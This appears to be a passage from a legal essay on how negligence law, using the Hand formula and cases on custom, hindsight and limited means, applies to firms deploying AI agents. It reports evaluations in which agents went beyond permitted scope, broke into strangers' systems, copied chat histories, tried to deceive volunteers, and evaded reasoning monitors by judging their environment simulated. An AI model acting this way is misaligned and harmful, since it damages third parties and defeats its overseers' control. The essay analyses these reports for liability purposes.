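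No small deployer would pay to find out how often agents attack the wrong machine. But since July, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed findings for free, so small firms now have less excuse for not knowing.

Hemel would trust custom more in an industry with a few dominant firms, or where the defendant is a public body, because such organizations have better reasons to pay for research. By that reasoning, a court should defer more to AISI's practices than to those of a dental-software company. But AISI was slow to change its practice even though such research is its job, so the deference should be limited.

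### Judging with hindsight

Any precaution looks more obvious after an accident. Hand's opinion is a small example. He wrote in 1932 that a good radio "can now be got at small cost," but the barges had sunk four years earlier. Coxe's evidence about how many tugs carried radios in 1928 mostly makes up for the difference in dates.

In other respects, both judges were careful not to judge the captains by hindsight. They did not blame them for failing to predict the storm from the sky or the barometer. They also accepted the decision to keep going once the gale had started, since turning back might have been worse. Hand gave less weight to an admission by the *Hooper*'s captain because the lawyer's question had wrongly called the forecast a "storm warning."

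The best protection against hindsight was what the four other tugs had done before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. Hand remarked that courts rarely get such evidence from impartial experts. He also acknowledged that some of the captains had partly followed one another, so their decisions were not fully independent.

A court judging an AI deployer could look for the same kind of evidence. If other organizations had closed their agents' connections before the accident, acting on the same public information, the precaution was probably reasonable at the time. If they did so only afterward, that shows the precaution was possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a careful firm would already have taken it.

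### Doctors and the glaucoma test

Judges may also be bad at deciding technical questions. Software is difficult because, as Choi points out, experts have long disagreed about what reasonable software development involves, and there is little evidence that one approach is safer than another. Medicine has a similar problem, and courts usually defer to custom there. A doctor who follows an established practice has normally met the standard of care, even if the practice belongs to a minority school that other doctors reject.

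The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington Supreme Court case. Barbara Helling's eye doctors did not test her for glaucoma until she was 32, and by then she had permanently lost much of her vision. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40. According to expert testimony quoted in the opinion, glaucoma affected about one in 25,000 people under 40, compared with 2% to 3% of people over 40.

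The court held that the doctors were negligent even though they had followed their profession's standard, and it did not leave the question to a jury. The pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and required no difficult judgment. The court cited *The T.J. Hooper*, which also involved a grave injury, a cheap device and a clear link between them. But it considered only the price of one test, although doctors would have had to test about 25,000 people to find one patient like Helling. A court can likewise underestimate the cost of a precaution for AI agents if it considers only the run that went wrong and ignores the thousands that did not.

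A concurring judge agreed with the result but not with calling the doctors careless. It seemed illogical to this judge for judges without medical training to say that specialists who had taken all the usual precautions had acted unreasonably. The judge also thought the court was coming close to strict liability, which makes a person pay for harm even after taking reasonable care.

*Helling* still applied in Washington after the state legislature passed a new statute on medical negligence. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the court held that reasonable prudence could still require more than doctors usually do. Another Washington statute requires the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider. According to LexPlug's summary of a later case, *Harris v. Groth*, the court concluded that the legislature had chosen those words to confirm *Helling*. Most other states kept the ordinary medical rule.

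The *Helling* decision may have changed medical practice more widely than it changed the law. *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (1983) measured an increase in glaucoma testing of people under 40 at centers in Pennsylvania and Maryland, and the available literature suggested that the change was nationwide. The timing fits, but it does not prove that *Helling* caused the increase. Similarly, Hurwitz and Lu describe how courts quickly accepted X-rays as evidence in the 1890s, and how doctors then adopted them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Court decisions can therefore create the customs that later courts use as evidence of reasonable care.

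Deployers have a weaker claim than doctors to be judged only by custom. A patient chooses a doctor and can ask questions, but the wholesaler did not know the agent existed. Deployers also lack the shared training that gives doctors common customs. The concern about technical competence is still a good reason for caution over live monitoring, where experts might reasonably prefer different methods. But a jury can understand a list of permitted addresses at least as easily as a radio, so the concern is a poor reason to excuse an open connection.

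Choi sees a case for judging AI developers by professional custom, but he would not excuse every common practice. He thinks some practices are so clearly unacceptable that a court can recognize them without an expert, and he wants a list of the worst ones for AI development, like those that exist for cybersecurity. A similar list for deployers could reasonably include telling an unfiltered agent to attack software and then leaving it unattended for a weekend with full internet access.

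## Weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents

Few people would defend leaving a connection open when a programmer could have closed it in minutes. More expensive precautions, such as software that monitors an agent all weekend, are harder to judge. In 1947, fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand proposed a test for them that lawyers call the Hand formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

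### A barge with nobody aboard

The formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier, carrying flour, with five other barges tied outside her. A tug came to move a barge from a neighboring group. Two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines, and soon all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom, and she sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

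The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for its own loss. Earlier decisions about absent bargees conflicted, and Hand thought no general rule was possible. The owner's duty depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how much damage would follow, and how burdensome adequate precautions would be.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He said the danger grows when a storm threatens, or when tugs are constantly moving barges around a crowded harbor. He weighed this against the bargee's need to go ashore at times, because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison." He held only that, in a busy wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and suggested that custom might settle it.

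The barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking but none of the damage from the collision, because a bargee on board could have called for help but could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. A firm deciding whether to pay for live monitoring should likewise count only the losses that monitoring would prevent.

American juries rarely hear the formula and usually decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger has found that laypeople tend to give less weight to the cost of a precaution, and more to the expected harm, than the formula does. A deployer could therefore lose even if the precaution it skipped would have cost slightly more than the harm it was expected to prevent.

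### Comparing one precaution at a time

B < PL is easy to misuse because few precautions remove the whole risk. Suppose a firm faces an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and a $10,000 precaution would reduce it by 5%. The burden is far below PL, but the firm would be spending $10,000 to prevent $5,000 of expected harm. The marginal form of the formula avoids this mistake by comparing the cost of each added precaution with the expected loss it removes, given the precautions already in place.

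The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) writes out this comparison for organizations that hold personal information. The Sedona Conference is a nonprofit legal research institute, and a working group on data security agreed on the text. Under its test, security is unreasonable if

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

Here H is the size of the harm, the subscript 1 stands for the controls the organization had, and the subscript 2 for the controls the claimant says it should have had. The left side is the extra burden, and the right side is the expected harm the change would have removed. No court has to follow this test, and one that did would have to adapt it for an agent that attacks a stranger, but it resolves several questions Hand left open.

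The burden of a precaution includes its disadvantages for everyone, not only the defendant, such as lost usefulness and any new dangers. Encrypting the traffic between two computers, for example, protects the data but can also hide an attack. The test is based on what the organization knew or could reasonably have known at the time. An organization cannot rely on a well-designed control that it set up badly if setting it up properly would have been worth the burden. The dental-software company could not rely on a default-deny list that a programmer had copied from the old configuration file, because that list would have let the agent through to the wholesaler.

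The Sedona Conference counts only harm for which the law gives a remedy. The wholesaler's $60,000 would not count in a state where the economic loss rule bars its claim. That makes sense for a court, but it is a poor way for a firm to plan, because the firm does not know whose machine its agent will enter or where the victim will sue.

### Small risks that cost nothing to remove

The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, reached a similar result without algebra in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* (No 2), decided in 1966. A ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged two other ships. The trial judge found, according to H2O's online casebook chapter *Wagon Mound No. 2*, that the ship's officers would have regarded the oil as very difficult to ignite on water and a fire as possible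 only in very exceptional circumstances. The judge therefore rejected the negligence claim.

The Privy Council reversed that decision. Lord Reid accepted that the risk was small but said a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only with "some valid reason," such as considerable expense. No such reason existed here. Discharging the oil was an offense, and stopping the discharge would have saved money, so B in Hand's formula was below zero. A case note, *The Wagon Mound No.2*, also quotes Reid's point that the discharge must have taken a considerable time, so a vigilant engineer would have noticed it early.

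This reasoning is useful when nobody knows P. If a precaution imposes no burden, the claimant only has to show that the risk was real and not far-fetched. An agent that summarizes files already on its machine needs no internet connection beyond its link to the model, so a deployer would struggle to give a valid reason for leaving one open. AISI had a reason, because its agents needed to download tools, and a court would have to weigh that reason against the danger.

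### A worked example with 2,000 runs a year

Suppose a software firm makes 2,000 agent runs a year in which the agent might reach the internet. A harmful run costs strangers $400,000 on average. Egress control costs $5,000 a year and removes 90% of the expected loss. Live monitoring costs $20,000 a year and removes 60%. These figures are invented.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported six harmful runs among the 141,006 it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the firm would have 0.085 harmful runs a year, or one about every twelve years. With a loss of $400,000 per harmful run, the expected loss is about $34,000 a year.

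| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss removed | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress control alone | $5,000 | $30,600 | Yes |
| Live monitoring alone | $20,000 | $20,400 | Barely |
| Live monitoring after egress control | $20,000 | $2,040 | No |
| Egress control after live monitoring | $5,000 | $12,250 | Yes |

The firm would be negligent not to have egress control, whichever precaution it considers first. Live monitoring is worth its cost only if the firm has no other precaution. Once egress control has reduced the expected loss to $3,400, monitoring can remove only 60% of that, or about $2,000. A claimant's lawyer could hide this by presenting both precautions as a package. The package costs $25,000 and removes about $32,700 of expected loss, so it is worth its cost, but only because egress control accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

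If a firm already has egress control, adding monitoring is worthwhile if harmful runs are common enough. Each run that would have been harmful without egress control still carries an expected loss of $40,000, and monitoring reduces that by $24,000. Monitoring costs $20,000 a year, so the firm would need about 0.83 such runs a year to break even. At 2,000 runs a year, that is one in 2,400, roughly ten times the rate in the reviewed runs.

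The table is based on the assumption that monitoring catches 60% of the attacks that get past the firewall. But the two precautions may catch some of the same attacks. A monitor that only flags unfamiliar addresses would add very little, because attacks that get past the firewall use addresses it allows. A monitor that checks the agent's behavior might catch more.

The evidence on how well monitors work is too limited to support a percentage. Anthropic tested several on the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the filters for dangerous actions in its Claude Code tool would have blocked two of the three. Another set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterward, missed the malicious package on PyPI because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

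### Two published rates that differ by a factor of 1,900

In AISI's July evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. If the firm put that rate into the formula, it would expect 164 harmful runs and a loss of about $66 million a year. The two rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

Anthropic divided the number of runs in which a model broke into somebody's real systems by the number of evaluation runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. It has not published how many of those runs had a working connection. The rate therefore depends on both the chance that a sandbox was open and the chance that the model used the opening to attack someone else's systems. The rate could be much too low for a firm whose agents always have a connection.

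AISI gave its agents open access in every run, so its rate does not include the chance of a faulty sandbox. It also counted attempts as well as break-ins and found no resulting real-world harm, so a run among the ten it counted might not have harmed any outsider.

The runs also put different amounts of pressure on the agent, and some of AISI's tasks looked impossible within the rules. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models were in roughly 30%. Giving an agent an impossible task can evidently matter more than anything else in the setup.

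The choice of model mattered too. According to AISI, 43 of its 122 runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Its figures imply that unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the Mythos 5 runs, one of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were not independent, because later agents used notes and accounts that an earlier agent had left.

Small samples are also a problem in the other data. Four of the six harmful runs in Anthropic's first review hit the same company during the same exercise. Counting them as one incident leaves three incidents and halves the expected loss in the worked example to about $17,000. Egress control still prevents much more expected loss than it costs, but live monitoring alone, which had barely justified its cost, now prevents only $10,200 and no longer does.

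The later discovery of a seventh harmful run barely changes the rate, but the choice of denominator changes it a lot. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found possible signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, in 9.2 million of them. Seven harmful runs in 9.2 million is about one in 1.3 million. That rate would favor a defendant, but it may understate the risk, because a web address in a transcript does not mean the agent could reach it, and many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

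None of these figures is a base rate for business use, because the harmful runs all came from hacking tests without the usual filters. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings. AISI's rate is most relevant to a small firm that gives an unfiltered agent an open connection and tells it to attack something.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

Hand knew the numbers would often be missing. The Sedona Conference notes that he questioned or even rejected a quantitative test in other cases. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he acknowledged the formula's "inherent uncertainties" but still thought it could help identify which factor would decide a case. The working group writes that a cynic would say judges and juries will choose whatever probability produces the result they want, and replies that security specialists have published methods for estimating likelihood,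 including a guide from NIST. Those methods help organize evidence, but they can't provide a base rate if nobody has measured one.

A firm can still calculate the break-even rate, the probability of harm at which a precaution just pays for itself. Then it only has to judge whether the real probability is higher or lower. The next table applies this method to the same invented firm. The lowest rate is the rate in the reviewed runs divided by 100, based on OpenAI's finding that normal product settings could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The highest rate assumes that one in 100 of AISI's unsanctioned runs would have cost a stranger $400,000.

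| Rate of harmful runs | Expected yearly loss | Egress control removes (cost $5,000) | Live monitoring then removes (cost $20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.35 million (reviewed runs, divided by 100) | $340 | $306 | $20 |
| 1 in 144,000 (egress control breaks even) | $5,560 | $5,000 | $333 |
| 1 in 23,500 (reviewed runs) | $34,000 | $30,600 | $2,040 |
| 1 in 2,400 (monitoring breaks even) | $333,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 |
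| 1 in 1,220 (AISI's runs, divided by 100) | $656,000 | $590,000 | $39,300 |

If the firm's agents attack software without filters, the bottom three rows apply, and egress control passes in all of them. The firm can buy it without settling on a value for P. Live monitoring passes in only some of those rows, so the firm needs to find out whether the tasks are solvable, how the chosen model has behaved in tests, and how many public sites the agent can use.

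If the agents do ordinary office work with their filters on, the top row may be the closer estimate. In that case the formula does not require a $5,000 system, though it may still require a cheaper one. If the rented machine came with a firewall and writing the list took an hour of someone's time, at a cost of $100, egress control would break even at one harmful run in 7.2 million.

The dental-software company's single weekend is easier to judge. Suppose writing the list would have cost $20 of a programmer's time and prevented the wholesaler's entire $60,000 loss. Leaving it out was then negligent unless the chance of such a break-in was below one in 3,000. The company would have trouble arguing that the chance was that low, because it had told its agent to find every weakness it could and had given it an open connection and an address that now belonged to a stranger.

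A clean record helps a defendant less than the firm might expect. After 2,000 runs with no harm, the true rate could be as high as one harmful run in 670, at 95% confidence. The firm would need about 7,200 clean runs, more than three and a half years' worth, to rule out a harm rate high enough for monitoring to pay for itself. Even then, the record would be reliable only if somebody had checked for harm, since most of the victims in the Irregular incidents did not notice the break-ins.

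Near misses provide information much sooner. A default-deny firewall can log every address it blocks, which shows how often an agent tries to connect somewhere it isn't allowed. Once the log shows dozens of attempts to reach strangers' machines, the firm can no longer use one in 23,500 as its estimate of how often an unrestricted agent would cause trouble. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's own risk scores and logged warnings can be evidence of what a reasonable person with the same tool would have foreseen. They mainly discuss developers, but the argument seems at least as strong for a deployer that kept such a log and ignored it.

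### Putting a person in charge of watching

Live monitoring sometimes requires a person to watch a screen, and the burden of that precaution is unusually hard to define. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary by Htin in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest, applies the Hand formula to human oversight. In one example, a hospital uses an AI tool to find tumors from patterns that doctors cannot see. If the law expects a doctor to check each result, the burden of the precaution (B) is effectively infinite, and the formula either becomes unusable or excuses everyone.

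People are also poor at watching systems that usually work. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, a robot guided participants through a simulated fire. It had already malfunctioned in front of them, but every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. People also become less attentive when they only have to watch. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so assigning an employee to watch one would raise B considerably and might reduce PL very little.

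Htin would require deployers to design the job around what people can do. Operators would practice responding to failures and, in "friction roles," would have to take an active step before the system continues. A small firm could require a programmer to approve each new address before the agent contacts it, which would take less time than watching a screen for 15 hours and would probably work better.

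Htin also thinks that if a deployer skips these design steps to save money and serious harm follows, its breach will be "mathematically evident." That goes too far, because a cheap precaution and a large loss do not establish negligence without some idea of how likely the loss was and how much the precaution would have reduced it.

The commentary proposes a way to measure P. Deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database, and insurers would use the data to set premiums. Htin says that a firm will adopt a safety measure if the firm's premium is higher than the cost of the measure, but the relevant figure is the reduction in the premium. A firm with a $34,000 premium would lose money on a $20,000 monitor that lowered the premium by $10,000. An insurer's discount for a particular control would be some of the best evidence available of what the control is worth.

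### Losses that are rare, large or hard to price

An average loss of $400,000 could mean that every harmful run costs about that much, or that 99 out of 100 cost $60,000 and the last costs $34 million. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but a twenty-person firm could never pay $34 million, so the victim would bear most of the loss.

The more practical problem is that a short record will probably not include the rare disaster. If one harmful run in 100 is catastrophic, a record of seven harmful runs has a 93% chance of containing no catastrophe. A firm that relied on that record would use $60,000 for L. Egress control would appear to prevent about $4,600 of harm a year, slightly less than its $5,000 cost, and the firm would wrongly decide not to buy it.

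A firm can reduce this error by estimating the worst plausible losses separately. If one harmful run in 1,000 might cause $100 million of damage, that possibility adds $100,000 to the average loss per harmful run. However, a claimant can justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. The Sedona Conference limits this by excluding risks that were neither known nor reasonably knowable. A court could also ask for evidence that the agent could have reached, for example, a hospital's equipment.

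Other harms are hard to price, however likely they are. One of Anthropic's models copied strangers' chat histories, and AISI's agents tried to deceive volunteers on an open-source project. Courts disagree on whether victims can recover for lost privacy or emotional distress, and the Sedona Conference takes no position. Working backward can help here too. At the rate in the reviewed runs, adding live monitoring after egress control breaks even if a harmful run causes about $3.9 million of harm on average. A jury might find it easier to decide whether an injury was worse than that than to put an exact price on it. A few copied email addresses probably wouldn't be, but a risk of patients dying easily could be.

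Pricing human injuries can also turn a jury against a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California court treated Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about the dangers of the Pinto's fuel system. The Sedona Conference, however, expects that a risk assessment written before a breach can help an organization defend itself. The effect probably depends largely on what the organization did next. An assessment would help the defense if it led the firm to close its agents' connections, but would help the claimant if it priced the harm to strangers and recommended doing nothing.

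### How much the agent's usefulness counts

Hand's B is what the firm gives up by taking the precaution, and a firm gives up almost nothing by blocking addresses its agent does not need. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes another argument available to AI developers, that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. Anyone who argues this, as a deployer might, confuses the benefit of the agent with the burden of the precaution. The agent's full value matters only if the claimant says the firm should not have run it at all.

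A precaution can make an agent less useful, however, and the Sedona Conference counts that loss as part of the burden. Suppose closing the connection stops the invented firm's agents from downloading the tools they need, and the firm loses $40,000 a year of useful testing. Closing it would then cost $45,000 in total and remove only $30,600 of expected loss, so reasonable care would not require it. The claimant's lawyer would then propose a different precaution, such as closing the connection and giving the agents a private copy of the tools. If that brought the total cost down to $9,000 with the same protection, the firm would again be negligent for leaving the connection open.

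It also matters who benefits. The Sedona Conference suggests asking whether the claimant or the public gained from the risky activity, and whether an affordable alternative would have been safer. The wholesaler gained nothing from the dental-software company's test. The dentists' patients gained something, because the test might have found weaknesses that exposed their records, but the company could have given them the same benefit with the connection closed.

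Some judges would not weigh an agent's usefulness. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing*, a study of English negligence law, identifies a competing approach that is plausibly the prevailing one in England. Under that approach, anyone who creates a substantial foreseeable risk is negligent, however difficult further precautions would be. A firm that could not make a dangerous agent reasonably safe would have to stop using it, even if the agent's value to the firm exceeded the harm it was likely to cause.

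The Hand formula is more lenient. After buying egress control, the invented firm still exposes strangers to about $3,400 of expected loss a year. Doubling the number of runs would double that loss, but the firm would be negligent under the formula only if another precaution had become worth its cost.

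## Allowing for small size and limited money

The Hand formula ignores how much money the defendant has, though a twenty-person company may feel that a court should expect less of it than of OpenAI. Judges have heard similar arguments for nearly two centuries and have usually rejected them when the defendant chose to do something dangerous.

### A haystack and a learner driver

In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land, near his neighbor's cottages. Badly stacked hay can ignite on its own, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks, but he said "he would chance it." He cut a chimney through the stack, which may have made matters worse. The stack caught fire, and the fire destroyed two cottages. His lawyer argued that the jury should ask only whether Menlove had honestly used his best judgment, since he was not to blame for lacking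 the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected that standard because it would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual," and held Menlove to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

Menlove had insured his own stock, and one judge thought this explained his answer. The dental-software company's sandbox likewise protected only the company.

Inexperience, like poor judgment, is no excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver mounted the curb, hit a lamp-post and injured her instructor. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary, *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, quotes Lord Justice Salmon's view that a learner owes people near the road the skill of a "reasonably competent and experienced driver." Lord Denning thought she owed her instructor the same skill.

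From 1986, Australian law held an inexperienced driver to a lower standard of care toward a passenger who had agreed to supervise. The High Court abandoned that exception in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Chief Justice Gleeson observed that four judges had applied the standard of an inexperienced driver to the same accident and reached four different results. He added that the driver "chose to drive" and so took on responsibility for the injuries a car can cause. In his view, starting an activity without the skill it needs can itself be negligent. If nobody at the dental-software company knew how to restrict the agent's connection, the wholesaler could argue that the company should not have started the agent.

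The skill required depends on the job. Choi suggests that the law might expect an AI modeler to have the skill of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but expect someone who cleans training data to have only that of a high school or college graduate. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a visiting tradesman pulled a door shut and fell when the handle, which the householder had fitted, came off. The English court asked what a reasonably skilled amateur carpenter would have done, and the householder won. A florist who connects a hosted agent to the shop's email might hope for similar treatment. But ordering an agent to break into software is much more dangerous than fitting a door handle, and there is no obvious reason to let amateurs do it less carefully than professionals.

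### Hazards that the defendant did not create

English and Commonwealth courts consider a defendant's means in some cases about hazards on land. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), a Privy Council case, lightning set fire to a 100-foot redgum tree in Western Australia. The landowner, Goldman, cleared the ground around the tree and sprayed it with water, and the tree came down a day later. He could then have put the fire out with water, but he left it to burn out. Three days later, the wind rose, the temperature reached 105°F, and the fire spread to his neighbors' properties.

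Lord Wilberforce said that a person with a hazard "thrust upon him through no seeking or fault of his own" must do only what is reasonable in his individual circumstances. The law should expect less of an infirm owner than of an able-bodied one. An owner with a small property and little money may do enough if he takes what steps he can and promptly asks a threatened neighbor to help pay for the rest. Goldman was still liable, because he could have put out the fire with little effort and no money.

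*Leakey v National Trust* (1980) confirmed the rule in England. Fea's *Means Test Liability* describes how a mound on the Trust's land cracked after a very dry summer and a wet autumn, and earth fell onto the neighbors' land. When the neighbors complained, the Trust invited them to deal with it themselves. The court held that the Trust owed them a duty of care. Lord Justice Megaw said that a defendant's ability to find the money matters when the necessary work is expensive, but that courts should judge this ability broadly, without examining bank accounts.

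Fea objected that an extremely careless owner with little money might get off more lightly than a wealthier owner who had taken great care. The same problem would arise with AI agents. If a charity and OpenAI ran identical agents in the same way, and one of the agents broke into a wholesaler's server, the wholesaler's claim might depend on whose agent it was.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Abbahall Ltd v Smee* (2002) shows how limited the exception is. Miss Smee received state benefits and lived in the upper floors of a London building. She had let the roof decay, and water leaked into Abbahall's ground floor. The trial judge made her pay only a quarter of the repair costs, partly because she had little money. The Court of Appeal raised her share to half, since both owners benefited from the roof. Justice Munby asked whether her share should rise again if she won the lottery. He accepted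 that means can matter in cases like *Goldman*, but said Miss Smee was choosing to live in a property she could not afford to maintain.

A deployer is much more like Miss Smee than like Goldman. The dental-software company chose its agent, gave it a task and left it running, so the hazard was not forced on the company.

*Goldman* fits some small organizations better, such as the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over. If that customer had discovered the intruders, a court following *Goldman* would have asked what the customer could reasonably do with its staff and money. Shutting down the application and alerting Modal would probably have been enough. Estates Gazette's *Lambert and others v Barratt Homes Ltd and another* reports a similar limit in a flooding case, where an occupier that had not caused the problem might owe its neighbors only a warning and the information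 it had. All these cases concern land, however, and an American court would not have to extend them to computers.

Some cases would fall in between, such as when an automatic update adds an agent to an accounting program that a charity already uses. The charity did not ask for the agent, so *Goldman* seems fair until somebody there learns what the agent can do. After that, continuing to use it is the charity's choice.

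### A country doctor without a scanner

In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), the Mississippi Supreme Court allowed for limited resources even when the defendant chose the activity. Terry Hall died after abdominal surgery. Her surgeon, Dr. Hilbun, had left her in stable condition and gone home. The hospital called him twice that night about a patient one door away, but he did not ask about Hall. Mississippi had traditionally judged doctors by local practice, to protect country doctors who had less training and equipment than city doctors.

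The court replaced that rule with two requirements. A doctor must have the knowledge and judgment of a minimally competent doctor in the same field anywhere in the United States. The doctor must also skillfully use whatever facilities, staff and equipment are reasonably available. For example, the court said a doctor in rural Noxubee County is hardly at fault for not performing a CAT scan if no scanner is available. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later called this a "resource-based national standard of care."

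The defense had called a surgeon who had moved to Mississippi from the Cleveland Clinic. He testified that the standard of care differed greatly between the two places. In Cleveland he had ten trainee doctors and a team of operating-room nurses, and in Mississippi he had neither. The court noted that he was describing differences in equipment and personnel, not in what a surgeon ought to know. Checking for common complications after surgery required knowledge more than equipment.

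Under this approach, a small deployer could not plead ignorance of the danger, but a court could excuse it for having no security engineer on call overnight and no custom monitoring software. This would not help the dental-software company much, because anyone who can rent a cloud machine can usually get a firewall with it.

The standard also requires doctors to know their own limits and what larger hospitals offer. If a patient can safely travel, the doctor may have to consider a transfer, taking into account the expense and how much better the other hospital is. The equivalent for a deployer would be handing a dangerous test to a company equipped to contain it. The case for handing it over is stronger than in medicine, because a patient may die without treatment, whereas the software company could have postponed its test by a week.

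### Smaller risk, higher unit costs and less money

"We're only a small firm" can mean three different things, and the law treats them differently.

Small size can mean that a firm exposes strangers to less risk. This matters in law because a firm that makes 50 agent runs a year will usually do less expected harm than one that makes 50,000 similar runs. But a small staff does not by itself mean a small risk, since one badly supervised weekend was enough to damage the wholesaler's records.

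Small size can also mean that a precaution costs more per run, and the law can take this into account too. For the invented firm with 2,000 runs a year, live monitoring costs $10 a run and by itself prevents slightly more than that in expected harm. A firm with 200 similar runs would pay $100 a run for the same protection, so under the Hand formula it would not be negligent to go without. However, the smaller firm should not count its low total risk and its high cost per run as separate reasons, because both result from having few runs.

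Simple precautions often avoid this problem. If closing the connection takes an hour of work that costs $100 and prevents 90% of the expected harm, it pays for itself after seven runs at the same rate of harm.

Finally, the firm may mean that it has less money. Ordinary negligence law makes little allowance for this. If a rich company making the same runs with the same equipment would be negligent without the precaution, the small firm's only remaining excuse is its lack of money. Some statutes do scale duties by size, but in those cases a legislature has chosen the threshold.

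### What economists say about wealth

Economic models of negligence usually leave out wealth as well, because a dollar spent on care counts the same whoever spends it. Arlen (1992), in *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?*, argued that this is right only if people are indifferent to risk. As Ganuza and Gomez (2003) summarize the argument in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, when injurers and victims dislike risk, the best level of care rises with the injurer's wealth, even if everyone has full insurance. The reason is distributional, and it applies only when society has no other way, such as subsidies, to help people with less money.

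Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson replied in 1995 that the result depends heavily on particular goals for distributing income. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that taxes and transfers are a better way to redistribute money, because adjusting a liability rule for that purpose also distorts how much care people take. Other scholars dispute that comparison. Even if Arlen's argument is right for individuals, it seems weak for companies. A company with little cash may have wealthy owners, and its victim may be another struggling company. Arlen wrote in *Tort Damages* (1998) that treating businesses as indifferent to risk may be accurate for many corporations.

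### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

Lack of money also weakens the incentive to be careful. A firm cannot pay out more than it has, so it may ignore the part of a possible loss that exceeds its assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. According to Ganuza and Gomez's summary of Shavell's 1986 analysis, a firm subject to a negligence rule takes too little care if its assets are below a certain level. That level is lower than the full harm because a firm can avoid liability altogether by meeting the standard of care.

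A hypothetical example shows why. A firm has $20,000 in assets and no insurance, and its agent might do $400,000 of harm to a stranger. The owners' other money can't be taken to pay damages. The table compares the firm's expected costs, including damages, under two legal standards.

| What the firm buys | Yearly cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm to strangers | Firm's expected cost if the law requires both precautions | Firm's expected cost if the law requires only egress control |
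|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10% | $40,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Egress control | $1,500 | 4% | $16,000 | $2,300 | $1,500 |
| Egress control and live monitoring | $8,000 | 1% | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

Buying both precautions is best for society because the total of precaution costs and expected harm is then lowest, at $12,000. But if the law requires both, the firm does best by buying neither and risking its $20,000. If the law requires only egress control, the firm buys it, and the expected harm to strangers falls from $40,000 to $16,000. The lower standard therefore produces more care here, and Ganuza and Gomez prove a general version of this result. They would set the standard at the socially best level of care or the highest level the firm would choose to meet, whichever is lower.

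This is the most rigorous argument for a lower standard, but it has serious limits. In the example, any firm with more than $162,500 to lose would buy both precautions under the stricter rule, so a lower standard would only make it less careful. To learn a firm's assets, a court would have to examine its bank accounts, which Megaw wanted to avoid. An owner could also keep a firm's assets low to qualify for the lower standard. And if the agent harmed somebody despite the egress control, the victim would get nothing, even though the firm has $20,000.

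*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, also by Miceli and Segerson, finds that care no longer rises steadily with wealth once the model includes litigation costs, so a court could not rely on a simple sliding scale based on wealth.

Shavell and others have studied ways to keep the standard of care high, such as requiring firms to carry liability insurance or hold minimum assets. Judges cannot easily impose such requirements in a negligence case, and insurance for AI is still hard to get.

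The victim's insurance also matters. Franzoni (2025) reports in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* that loading, the part of a premium above the expected claims, is often 30% to 40%. He concludes that costly insurance and dislike of risk justify a higher standard of care under negligence. The wholesaler must bear or insure any loss that happens despite reasonable care, so it has the same reason to want a strict standard as the software company has to want a lenient one.

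### Competition, access and small security teams

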